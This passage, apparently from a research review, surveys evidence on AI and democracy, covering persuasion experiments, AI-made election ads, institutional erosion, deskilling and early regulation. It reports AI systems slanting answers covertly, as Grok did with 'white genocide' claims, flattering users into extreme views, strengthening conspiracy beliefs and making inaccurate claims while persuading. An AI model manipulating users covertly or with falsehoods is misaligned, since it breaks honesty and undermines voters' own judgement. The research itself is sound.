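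Fakes can damage that trust even when they fool few people. In a 2020 experiment with 2,005 people in Britain, Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick found that a fake video of Barack Obama was more likely to leave viewers unsure than to deceive them, and that those who were unsure trusted news on social media less.

Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the liar's dividend in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Politicians who dismissed a real scandal as misinformation won back some support when the evidence was a written report, but not when it was a video. The experiments predate cheap and convincing fake video, so dismissing a video may now work too.

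Trust in news had fallen a long way before synthetic media became widespread. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans with a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the mass media fell from 72% in 1976 to 32% in 2016, and was 28% in 2025. The Reuters Institute, which surveys dozens of countries, found that 40% of people trusted most news most of the time in 2025, the same as in the previous two years. This steady figure suggests that synthetic media isn't destroying trust in news everywhere, though a survey about news in general could miss growing doubt about recordings in particular.

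### Arguing with an AI about conspiracies

Chatbots can also bring people closer to the facts. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. Some then discussed the theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which was instructed to change their minds, while others discussed an unrelated topic with it. Three rounds of conversation about the theory reduced belief in it by about 20% on average, and the effect hadn't faded two months later. A professional fact-checker reviewed 128 of the AI's claims and found one misleading and none false.

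Personalisation probably helped, because a believer usually has particular reasons that an AI can answer and a general article can't. In later experiments, Costello and colleagues found that the effect depended on the AI supplying factual counterevidence. Esther Boissin and colleagues replicated the result with 955 people in 2025 and found that it held even when people thought they were talking to a human expert.

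The same method can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In a 2026 study of 2,724 Americans, Costello and another group of colleagues had GPT-4o argue either for or against a conspiracy theory each participant was unsure about. It was about as good at strengthening the belief as at weakening it, and participants rated it more highly when it argued for the conspiracy. Telling the model to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to mislead, and a later conversation could correct the new false beliefs.

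Whether chatbots bring people together depends a lot on their instructions and on what users ask for. Nikhil Sharma, Q. Vera Liao and Ziang Xiao (2024) found that people asked more one-sided questions when they searched with a chatbot than with an ordinary search engine, and that a chatbot that shared their opinion made this worse. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a study in which a single conversation with a flattering AI left people with more extreme political views. By contrast, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues (2024) had an AI system draft statements for small groups in Britain whose members disagreed about political questions. The members preferred its statements to those of human mediators and were less divided afterwards.

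In these experiments, researchers also chose which AI participants talked to. At home, someone who believes the moon landings were faked can choose a chatbot that agrees, or never raise the subject.

### From individuals to a society

Even perfect experiments on individuals could misestimate the effect on a whole society. Suppose Anna gives up ChatGPT for two weeks and calls Ben for advice instead. Ben gains a conversation too, but a trial that measures only Anna misses it. And if everyone else relies on chatbots, even someone who has never used one gets fewer calls. The effect on a society could therefore be larger than the 0.10 that Zhao and colleagues found, or smaller if people who no longer ask one another for recipes find other reasons to meet.

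Small average effects can still matter when they reach everyone. More than a billion people worldwide report loneliness, according to a Gallup figure cited by Fortune (2026). In a hypothetical country of 50 million adults, loneliness follows a bell curve and the top 20% count as severely lonely. If everyone became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations, that share would fall to about 17%, leaving 1.3 million fewer people severely lonely.

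Shared facts are even harder to study one person at a time, because they depend on how much people's knowledge overlaps. Suppose 40 facts matter to a town's decisions, and every resident knows the same ten from the evening news. They then switch to chatbots, and each resident knows 15 facts instead, which vary with what they ask. An experiment that tested residents individually would show a gain. But if each person's 15 facts are a random selection, two neighbours would have only five or six in common on average (15 × 15 / 40).

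A survey could detect a loss of shared facts by asking a large sample the same factual questions every year and reporting how much people's answers overlap, as well as how many they get right. For personal ties, national time-use diaries already record how long people, including those who don't use AI, spend with others. As with caseworkers' skills, isolating AI's effect would require comparing places that adopt it at different times.

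Facebook opened to American colleges one after another, so researchers could compare colleges that had it with colleges that did not yet have it. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin did this in *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022) and found that students' mental health got worse after Facebook reached their college. Whole campuses joined at about the same time, so the comparison included effects that students had on one another.

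Social media also affected social ties and shared facts before chatbots existed. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Americans to leave Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. The participants spent more time with family and friends and became less politically polarised, but they also knew less about the news. In Bosnia and Herzegovina, Nejla Asimovic and colleagues found that people who left Facebook around the anniversary of the Srebrenica genocide thought worse of other ethnic groups, particularly if they lived among their own ethnic group. For some, Facebook may have been one of the few places where they met people from other groups.

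## Evidence on elections, public institutions and the state's need for citizens

People can grow lonelier and agree with their neighbours on fewer facts and still vote in well-run elections. To weaken democracy itself, AI would have to change how people vote, make public institutions work less well, or give governments less reason to care what citizens want. Researchers have tested AI's effect on voters in very large experiments. The claim about institutions still rests mostly on argument, and the evidence for the claim about governments comes from oil states.

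### How far a chatbot can move a voter

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiments on political persuasion by AI. British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI model that was trying to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. The experiments collected 76,977 responses and covered 19 models and 707 issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

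Models told only to be persuasive moved people's opinions by 8.3 points compared with a control group, while those told to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed 36% to 42% of the original change.

Giving a model personal details about the user made it less than one point more persuasive, and using ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 points. Developers' later adjustments could matter more, since two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points. A small model that anyone can download became about as persuasive as the older of those versions when a second model picked the best of a dozen or more draft replies. A campaign can therefore use a persuasive model without a leading AI company's cooperation.

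More persuasive methods tended to make the models less accurate. About 78% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate under other instructions, but only 62% were when it was told to fill its arguments with facts. The most persuasive combination of methods moved opinion by an estimated 15.9 points, and nearly 30% of the claims it produced were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. But instructing a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive. The false claims seem to be a by-product of making 22 checkable claims in one short conversation, so a developer might be able to remove many of them without making the model much less persuasive.

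People's opinions on policy are easier to change than their choice between two famous politicians. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, Nature, 2025) tested whether talking with an AI could change that choice before three national elections. The table shows the share of people who said they would vote for a candidate after an AI argued for that candidate, minus the share who said so after an AI argued for the rival.

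| Election | Participants | Difference in stated votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | Harris 3.1 points, Trump 2.2 |
| Canada, 2025 | About 1,500 | Carney 8.4 points, Poilievre 9.8 |
| Poland, 2025 | About 2,100 | Trzaskowski 9.5 points, Nawrocki 6.3 |

These differences exaggerate what one side could gain, because they combine a push towards one candidate with a push towards the other. Between the start and end of the conversation, Americans who talked to the AI arguing for Harris moved 2.1 points towards her, and those who talked to the one arguing for Trump moved 1.4 points towards him. The Canadian and Polish estimates are also much less precise than the American ones. In Canada, the AI that argued for Poilievre gained him 7.2 points when it could use facts and 2.5 when it had to avoid them.

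Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, note that political advertising shifts votes by less than one point on a realistic estimate, so even the American effects are comparatively large. Roughly a third of the effect on how people rated the candidates remained a month later. The biggest shift was on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. About 500 people moved by more than ten points on a 100-point scale, according to Scientific American. Most voters had probably thought less about psychedelics than about Donald Trump, which may explain the larger shift.

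In all three countries, the AI made more inaccurate claims when it argued for the candidate on the right. Lin and colleagues had an AI check the claims. That AI could have been biased, but a panel of about 800 Democrats and Republicans agreed, on average, with its verdict on each of 80 sample statements.

AI can also be more persuasive than expert human persuaders. In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it 4.6 points more. The debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. But when the AI had to write as slowly and briefly as a person, it only matched debaters who had since practised against it. Its advantage seems to come from delivering far more information, which works in a text chat but might not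 work in face-to-face canvassing.

A voter who learns three true facts about a tax plan and switches sides keeps her agency, because she has formed her own judgement, and probably a better one. She loses some agency if the facts are false, or if she doesn't know that anyone is trying to persuade her. People in Lin's experiments did know that they were being persuaded, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

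### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. The claims were so out of place that people noticed, but a more careful company could slant its assistant's answers slightly without telling users. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested how much this would change users' political views.

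The researchers built their own chatbot, recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, and let them get used to it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one randomly chosen group used a version that argued against their opinion of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an ordinary version, and at the end some of them also had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

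The open conversation shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations and eight weeks of hints by 0.034, about a tenth as much. On a hypothetical ballot to pay everyone $1,500 a month, these shifts correspond to 21 percentage points for the conversation and 1 point for the hints. The 1-point estimate is compatible with no effect (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). The effect of the hints did not clearly grow over the eight weeks, although one would expect it to if small nudges accumulated.

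Velez and colleagues think the main obstacle was a lack of opportunities. They paid people to have at least ten conversations a week, but after five weeks only a third of the group had seen any mention of basic income. They then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, and 40% of the group still never saw basic income mentioned.

That can't be the whole explanation, though. If the hints did nothing to people who never saw them, the effect on the other 60% was 0.034 / 0.60, or about 0.057, still only a sixth of the effect of one open conversation. The hints were probably too brief to do much. The comparison also favors the open conversation because the researchers measured its effect immediately. If that effect faded as quickly as the effects in Hackenburg's British experiments, it would be about 0.14 after a month, roughly four times the effect of the hints.

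In an earlier and more worrying part of the experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was secretly slanted in favour of social media for some of them and balanced for the rest. The slanted version shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. So hidden persuasion can work when the user is already discussing the subject. Few people ask a chatbot about basic income, but many more might ask about the candidates in the week before an election, and nobody has yet run this experiment on those users.

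A small effect could also matter if it reached enough people. Suppose a country has 10 million voters, and a campaign gets 200,000 of them to talk to its chatbot. If 3% switch to its candidate and a third of those don't switch back, the campaign gains 2,000 votes. An assistant with a hidden slant, used by half the voters, would gain 50,000 votes if it moved just 1% of them. Open persuasion is far stronger per person, but hidden persuasion could win more votes if its true effect is near one percentage point.

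### The elections of 2024 and 2026

Many commentators predicted that AI would flood voters with convincing lies in 2024, when several of the world's largest democracies held elections. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, reviewed the evidence afterwards and concluded that the predicted effects hadn't happened and that traditional influences had mattered more. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during that year's major elections. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at 78 political uses of AI from 2024 and found no intent to deceive in half of them. They thought most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI.

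This is good evidence that fakes were not widespread, because fakes have to be public to work. It is weaker evidence about private conversations with chatbots, which fact-checkers don't see and which were much less common in 2024 than they are now.

American campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). The multiple is large because 2024 spending was small, at most about $62,000 by these figures. The tracking firm AdImpact had forecast $10.8 billion of political advertising for the whole 2026 cycle, so AI-generated ads would account for less than 2% of it.

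By mid-October the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had counted 220 ads made at least partly with AI (Greenwood, 2026, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*). More than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, attribute this partly to a patchwork of state laws. But the undisclosed videos differ widely in how likely they are to mislead. An AI-generated hospital corridor used in place of stock footage misleads hardly anyone, while a Texas Senate candidate's fabricated monologue might mislead many people.

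None of these figures shows that AI changed a vote. Spending measures how hard campaigns tried to reach people, and campaigns would have bought much of the airtime without AI. The effect would also be hard to isolate afterwards because Republican-affiliated groups ran 90% of the ads, so comparing districts with and without AI ads would mostly compare Republican campaigns with Democratic ones. A campaign could measure the effect by randomly choosing which districts see an AI-made version of an ad and comparing the official results.

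The strongest evidence for the claim of erosion would be that a popular assistant had favoured one side across several elections and that its users' votes had shifted towards that side. Such a bias would give a company lasting influence that voters couldn't see or vote out. This part of the claim would be much weaker if hidden persuasion about candidates were as weak as it was about basic income, even in an election year and with people's usual assistants.

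### Expertise, argument and accountability

Voters can choose well and still get poor government if the institutions that act for them stop working. The legal scholars Hartzog and Silbey (2025) argue in *How AI Destroys Institutions* that current AI will destroy civic institutions such as the courts, universities and the press, because it erodes expertise, cuts decision-making short and isolates people from one another.

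These harms could combine at a local newspaper. A trainee learns which councillors dodge questions by sitting through council meetings, and she misses this if software writes the summaries. The editor used to argue with the staff about what to put on the front page, but now accepts the software's ranking. Reporters who rarely talk to one another are then less likely to notice that the paper has stopped covering the benefits office, and nobody has to defend the omission because nobody decided on it. According to the legal review site Jotwell, Hartzog and Silbey are particularly concerned that offloading mental work interrupts the slow transfer of know-how within an institution.

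Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?* objects that they never say what they are comparing AI with. Courts, universities and newspapers often fall well short of their ideals already, so they could fall short with AI and still be no worse than they are now.

Suppose caseworkers get 12% of benefit claims wrong and later correct half of those mistakes, leaving 6% of claimants with a wrong decision. An AI system gets only 8% wrong, but hardly anyone can challenge it, so the office corrects only a tenth of its mistakes. That leaves 7.2% of claimants with a wrong decision, even though the AI is more accurate. If the office corrected more than a quarter of the AI's mistakes, claimants would be better off with the AI. Hartzog and Silbey could be right about a particular office even by a realistic standard, but that depends on how well the office corrects mistakes, which the design of AI doesn't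 determine. Robodebt is a good example of correction failing, but it involved simple arithmetic and stubborn officials rather than AI.

### When public offices can't keep up

*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues at the research group EuroSafeAI and elsewhere, describes government as a loop in which people send in votes, complaints and requests, officials turn these into decisions, and the public learns the results and responds. AI can damage any stage, and the stages are easier to check separately than the problem as a whole.

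Officials have always relied on complaints taking effort to make. After the 2020 US election, activists sent so many requests for public records that Maricopa County in Arizona had to move staff away from running elections. AI makes such requests almost effortless. It can also force the state into laborious investigations. In January 2024, a robocall using a fake Joe Biden voice reached an estimated 25,000 New Hampshire voters and set off an investigation across several states.

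It is hard to filter out AI-generated submissions without also rejecting genuine ones. Suppose an agency gets 10,000 genuine comments and 90,000 synthetic ones, and its filter classifies 95% of each correctly. It rejects 500 genuine comments and lets through 4,500 synthetic ones, which make up about a third of those that remain. A stricter filter would let through fewer synthetic comments but reject more genuine ones. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues expect agencies to respond with longer forms or paid fast tracks, which would favour people with time and money.

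Floods like this also happened before modern AI. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 federal plan to repeal internet rules were fake, including 7.7 million from a single college student. The effort of complaining was also an unfair filter, because it kept out people with good cases who couldn't write a formal letter. If AI doubles the number of appeals and officials uphold as large a share as before, it has exposed mistakes that used to go unchallenged. Agencies need to record the outcomes of submissions, because the number alone won't show whether an increase comes from valid complaints or an attack.

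In the draft, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also argue that AI makes decisions harder to audit. A court can cross-examine an official, but the reasoning a model displays may not be how it reached its answer. There may also be millions of decisions to review, and the developer may keep the details secret. They accept that human officials can hide their reasons too, but think that doubtful explanations, huge volume and secrecy together overwhelm the usual checks.

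They also worry that governments import values along with the software. Developers decide what a model will discuss and which arguments it treats as legitimate. A ministry that lacks the skill to change these settings in effect adopts them as policy without a vote in parliament. Ministries can reduce this risk by adapting models that anyone can download, but someone still has to decide whose values the model should reflect.

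Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues say all the problems they describe are already visible to some degree. Their examples show that the mechanisms are real, but several, including the one from Maricopa County, did not depend on modern AI. The examples also don't measure whether any government has become slower or less accountable because of AI.

### AI that helps people deliberate

The same draft gives a counterexample from Taiwan, where scammers were using fake videos of public figures in online ads in 2024. The government brought together 447 randomly selected citizens in 44 online rooms, and an AI system combined their proposals on the same day. The citizens wanted to make platforms liable and require labels on unsigned ads, rather than have officials judge what people may say. Parliament passed a law with support from several parties, and impersonation ads fell by 94% within a year.

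The 94% fall is evidence for the law rather than for AI-assisted deliberation, and without a comparison we can't tell how much of it the law caused. Parliament might also have passed something similar without an assembly. Audrey Tang, who co-wrote the draft, was Taiwan's digital minister at the time and so isn't a neutral judge. Still, the government did use AI to hear from ordinary people more quickly, and then acted on what they said. Random selection also protected the assembly from a flood of fake participants.

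*Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial that provides better evidence that AI can improve political conversation. Pairs of people discussed a divisive political topic online, and one person in some pairs had an AI assistant that suggested ways to phrase messages, which they could accept, edit or ignore. The partners of people with the assistant rated the conversation more highly, and both people became more willing to let opponents express and advocate their views. Neither side's policy positions changed. However, each pair had only one conversation and did not have to make a decision.

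Hartzog and Silbey are therefore wrong if they mean that AI must damage deliberation. They could still be right about how most institutions will use it, since institutions can save money by cutting staff but would have to fund assemblies.

Benefits offices could help settle whether AI erodes public institutions by recording how many wrong decisions they correct, how long corrections take, and whether they can reconstruct the reasons for a decision. If offices that adopt AI get worse on these measures than similar offices that don't, the case for erosion would be much stronger, particularly if they can't recover when they rehire staff. If offices that adopt AI correct as many mistakes, and correct them faster, the argument that AI is inherently destructive would mostly fail.

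### Do governments that don't need taxes stop listening?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that even well-run institutions might stop serving people once the state no longer needs their work. The closest historical test is whether oil money makes governments less answerable to their citizens. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues write that states living on resource revenue "consistently exhibit weaker democratic accountability", but the research is more divided than this suggests.

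In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he accounted for income and other differences. The pattern also held outside the Middle East, and exports of other minerals had a similar effect. Ross found some support for three explanations. Governments with oil money can keep taxes low and spend generously, which weakens demands for a say in government. They can also pay for more police and soldiers. And their countries can get rich without the education and new kinds of work that tend to help people organise.

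Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), using data going back as far as 1800. They argued that comparing different countries can mislead. Suppose a kingdom scores 2 out of 10 for democracy both before and after it finds oil, while a republic without oil scores 8 throughout. Comparing the two makes oil look very harmful to democracy, although the kingdom's score never changed. When Haber and Menaldo followed countries over time, they found no general tendency for greater reliance on resources to make countries less democratic. In some tests, it made them slightly more democratic.

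Haber and Menaldo also compared oil producers with neighbours that had little oil, and still found no resource curse. This comparison matters because a defender of Ross could argue that oil might have stopped the kingdom from becoming more democratic. If similar kingdoms without oil rose from 2 to 6 while this one stayed at 2, oil could have kept its score four points lower, even though the score never fell.

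In 2014, Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross gave a more convincing answer. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then took over the industry and its profits. Using Haber and Menaldo's own data, Andersen and Ross found that oil made a transition to democracy less likely only after this change.

If they are right, it matters who receives the money, not how much a country produces. The comparison with AI is then less direct, because private companies currently earn most of the profits from AI. A government would be in the position of an oil-funded ruler only once it taxed or owned enough of AI to fund itself. Until then, the more immediate worry is that companies that need few people will gain influence over a government that still needs many.

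The evidence is also mainly about dictatorships surviving, so it doesn't show whether votes would lose their influence in an established democracy. Ireland is a mildly reassuring example. More than a quarter of its tax revenue comes from company profits, and ten companies pay more than half of that, yet it remains one of the world's highest-rated democracies. But Ireland still needs its people to work, so its example shows only what happens when the tax base shifts toward company profits.

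An experiment in Indonesia gives the theory some support at the level of individuals. Laura Paler (2013) found that people were more willing to monitor their local government when a campaign made them think of its budget as their taxes rather than as a windfall. People may therefore monitor a government less closely if AI profits fund it, even if they keep every legal right to object. Better information about how the government spends its money could partly offset this.

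### Are workers becoming dispensable?

None of this matters unless AI first makes much of the workforce unnecessary. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US reported that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if its pre-pandemic trend had continued. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The shortfall came from reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and the two organisations named AI as a possible cause.

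The timing is a reason for caution, because the decline began only five months after ChatGPT came out, before most employers could have reorganised much work around it. Interest rates had also risen sharply, and many technology companies were shedding staff they had hired during the pandemic. The figure of 1.5 million also depends on the assumption that white-collar jobs would otherwise have kept growing at their earlier rate. On the other hand, if AI first replaced the work that juniors do, we would expect hiring to fall. This hurts people who don't have a job, so they don't appear in counts of layoffs.

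Productivity figures don't yet suggest that AI is replacing people on a large scale. If companies were producing the same amount with far fewer workers, output per worker should rise sharply. The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". He estimates that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. So far, AI has added to the economy mainly through construction and rising share prices, which don't make workers unnecessary. But productivity data arrive late and are often revised, and companies may take years to reorganise around a new technology.

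The missing jobs amount to about 1% of US employment, and the country has gained jobs overall. The federal government also still depends heavily on workers for revenue. In the 2024 fiscal year, individual income taxes and payroll taxes supplied about 84% of federal revenue, although some of the income tax falls on investments rather than wages. The tax on company profits supplied 11%.

The hypothesis would look much stronger if taxes on wages supplied a falling share of revenue in several democracies and their governments then cut school funding or broke election promises more than similar governments elsewhere. It would also gain support if strikes stopped winning concessions in industries that had automated. The hypothesis would look weaker if democracies came to get most of their revenue from AI profits and their voters could still vote out a government and get its policies reversed.

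## Whether lost agency can be recovered and whether early rules work

If voters can still get bad policies reversed, a country can make some mistakes with AI and correct them later. The case for acting early is strong only if lost skills and institutions are hard to recover, and if rules that governments make before they fully understand a problem tend to help. Most of the evidence on both points predates modern AI.

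### Getting a skill back

Most experiments on AI and skill test people only once, right after the AI is taken away. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes experiments in which 1,222 people did arithmetic or reading comprehension tasks, some with AI help. After losing that help, people did worse and gave up more often than those who had never had it. But they had used the AI for only 10 to 15 minutes, which is too short a time to forget arithmetic, so they had probably stopped trying as hard. Only a later test could show how long the drop in effort lasts.

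Positive results have the same limitation. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), less-educated people who had used AI for a task scored 0.171 standard deviations higher on questions they then answered without AI. The questions came right after the task and were about that task, so the researchers avoid calling the gain learning.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* reports that people did worse without AI than their earlier results with it suggested. An office that monitors only its output while using AI may therefore wrongly conclude that it could manage without the software.

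Some researchers think dependence on AI can become irreversible. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) models this mathematically, with a forgetting rate fitted to data on students, endoscopists, GPS users and airline pilots. The rate was chosen in each case to reproduce the observed decline, so the close match is only weak evidence for the model. One of the figures is a 17% shortfall in exam scores from Hamsa Bastani's study of students in Turkey, but those students were learning something new, so they hadn't forgotten anything. Even a steep decline doesn't show whether people would recover with practice.

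Older research suggests people would often regain skills they lost to AI. In 1885 the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus reported that he relearned forgotten lists faster than he had first learned them. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, calls deskilling the simplest kind of harm to repair in principle, because a hospital can bring back the practice that AI displaced. It also calls deskilling the easiest to see, because doctors do worse on assessments they used to pass. But the decline shows only if the hospital still assesses them without AI. Trainees who never learned the skill would also have to learn it from scratch.

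Organisations can find it much harder than individuals to recover a lost skill. In the 2000s the US nuclear weapons programme needed more of a secret material code-named Fogbank, which it had last made in the 1980s. According to a 2009 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, the programme had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left. It took years to make the material again. The US Naval Academy, which stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s, had an easier time resuming it in 2015. Another federal academy, for merchant sailors, had never stopped teaching it. Similarly, a benefits office that automates could relearn how to process claims by hand from a neighbouring office that still does so, but if every office automates at once, they could all lose that knowledge,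 as the Fogbank programme did.

### How pilots keep flying by hand

Airlines have worried about this problem for decades. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied the level of automation. The pilots could still handle the controls and scan the instruments fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. If office work is similar, a caseworker who relies on software will stop noticing oddities in a claim long before she forgets how to fill in the form.

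Regulators require pilots to keep practising. A US airline pilot who carries passengers must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days and return regularly to a simulator for checks. In 2009 an Air France crew lost control of a working aircraft after the autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic, and 228 people died. The US aviation regulator later urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, and since 2019 it has required simulator training in recovering from a full stall.

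Even so, the US Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2016 that the regulator was poorly placed to know how often airline pilots flew by hand. If that is true of an industry with flight recorders and a strong safety culture, a welfare ministry is unlikely to do better without a deliberate effort. A plane crash also forces an investigation, whereas a wrongly refused claim usually affects one family and is filed away.

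There is little evidence on whether personal ties recover, but it is mildly encouraging. Two weeks after the trial by Zhao and colleagues ended, the people who had given up AI assistants were still slightly less lonely than the others, which suggests that they had quickly recovered some of what they had lost.

### Do democracies recover?

Researchers know much more about how often countries recover from democratic decline. In *When Autocratization Is Reversed* (2025), Marina Nord and colleagues at the V-Dem Institute counted 102 episodes since 1900 in which democracy declined and soon improved. About half of all declines turned around like this, as did roughly 70% of those in the last 30 years. In about 90% of the turnarounds, democracy returned to its earlier level or a higher one.

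In *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (2025), Matías Bianchi, Nic Cheeseman and Jennifer Cyr argue that in nearly 90% of recent democratic recoveries, democracy declined again within about five years.

Both findings can be right. Suppose a country's democracy score falls from 0.70 to 0.50, climbs back to 0.72, and is down to 0.60 five years later. Nord and colleagues would count a full recovery, and Bianchi and colleagues would count a failed one. If both findings applied to the same recent declines, about 63% of countries would return to their original score (0.7 × 0.9), but only about 6% would stay there. This estimate is crude because the two groups may not have counted the same cases, but it shows that the recovery rate depends heavily on how recovery is defined.

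Poland shows why recoveries may not last. In 2023, voters removed a government that had taken control of much of the judiciary, but presidents allied with the losing party have since blocked many of the new government's court reforms, so the damage has outlasted the government that caused it.

A bigger worry is that this history may not be a guide for AI. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, lawmakers got into the parliament building and voted it down within hours. The Constitutional Court, which later removed him, gave part of the credit to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could remove this kind of protection. Past recovery rates come entirely from states that still needed people to obey, so they would overstate the chances of recovery in a state that didn't.

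### A treaty that tightened as knowledge grew

The best-known success of early regulation is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then used in spray cans and refrigerators, could break down the ozone layer. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. When governments signed the treaty two years later, researchers hadn't yet established that CFCs were causing the hole.

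The treaty at first required only a 50% cut in the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. It also required regular scientific reviews and let governments tighten the limits. Governments agreed on a complete phase-out in 1990, and in 1992 rich countries moved their deadline forward to 1996. Poorer countries had longer and received money to help them switch. A 2022 United Nations assessment expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2040 in most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica. Paul Newman and colleagues estimated that without regulation about two thirds of the world's ozone would have been gone by 2065.

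Ozone depletion looks a lot like the problem described in the case for acting early on AI. A single can of hairspray did negligible harm, but the damage built up unseen and will outlast its cause by decades. Governments also found a practical answer to Collingridge's dilemma by starting with a limited rule and revising it.

But scientists could measure ozone anywhere in the world with instruments that everyone trusted. When emissions of one banned CFC rose unexpectedly after 2012, monitoring stations detected the increase and researchers traced much of it to eastern China. Nobody has a comparable measure of human agency. Only a few companies made CFCs, and some of them, including DuPont, expected to sell the replacements. AI companies have no such reason to welcome a rule that requires offices to keep more human staff.

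### Social media and Australia's age limit

Governments mostly waited to regulate social media. Facebook opened to anyone aged 13 or over in 2006. Company research leaked in 2021 showed that Facebook knew Instagram made many teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. Australia's parliament passed a minimum age of 16 for social media in November 2024, and the rules took effect on 10 December 2025, 19 years after Facebook opened to the public.

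After all that waiting, the evidence is still surprisingly uncertain. Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents*, note that overviews of the research have found only small associations between social media use and teenagers' mental health. *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health*, an Australian cohort study, also describes earlier results as weak or inconsistent, and attributes this partly to poor methods. A study for the Australian government found that about 70% of children aged 10 to 15 had seen harmful content, according to *Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions* (2026). That is a reason for concern, but it doesn't show that an age limit would help.

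The law requires ten platforms, including TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from holding accounts. Children and their parents face no penalty. The first results come from *Early days, early insights* (2026), a survey by Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner. It compares answers from just before the rules took effect with answers three months later.

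| | Before | Three months later |
|---|---|---|
| Children aged 10 to 15 with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children who say most people their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Children who say those without it are missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Parents who feel pressure to allow what other parents allow | 22.6% | 17.3% |
| Parents unaware of their child's recent social media use | 23.3% | 33.3% |

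About a fifth of the children who would otherwise have had accounts no longer had them, and most of the rest kept theirs easily. Half of those who still had an account said the platform hadn't asked them to confirm their age. The regulator's earlier compliance report, the eSafety Commissioner's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), found that some platforms let children repeat the same age check until they passed.

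Children also don't need an account to watch videos. The share who used social media at all fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026). A University of Newcastle study of 408 adolescents similarly found that more than 85% of under-16s were still using restricted platforms, as Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports. Most children in the regulator's survey noticed little or no change in their wellbeing. In June the government announced plans to double the maximum fine to A$99 million, and the prime minister complained that too many children were still on social media, according to the South China Morning Post's *Australia PM* (2026).

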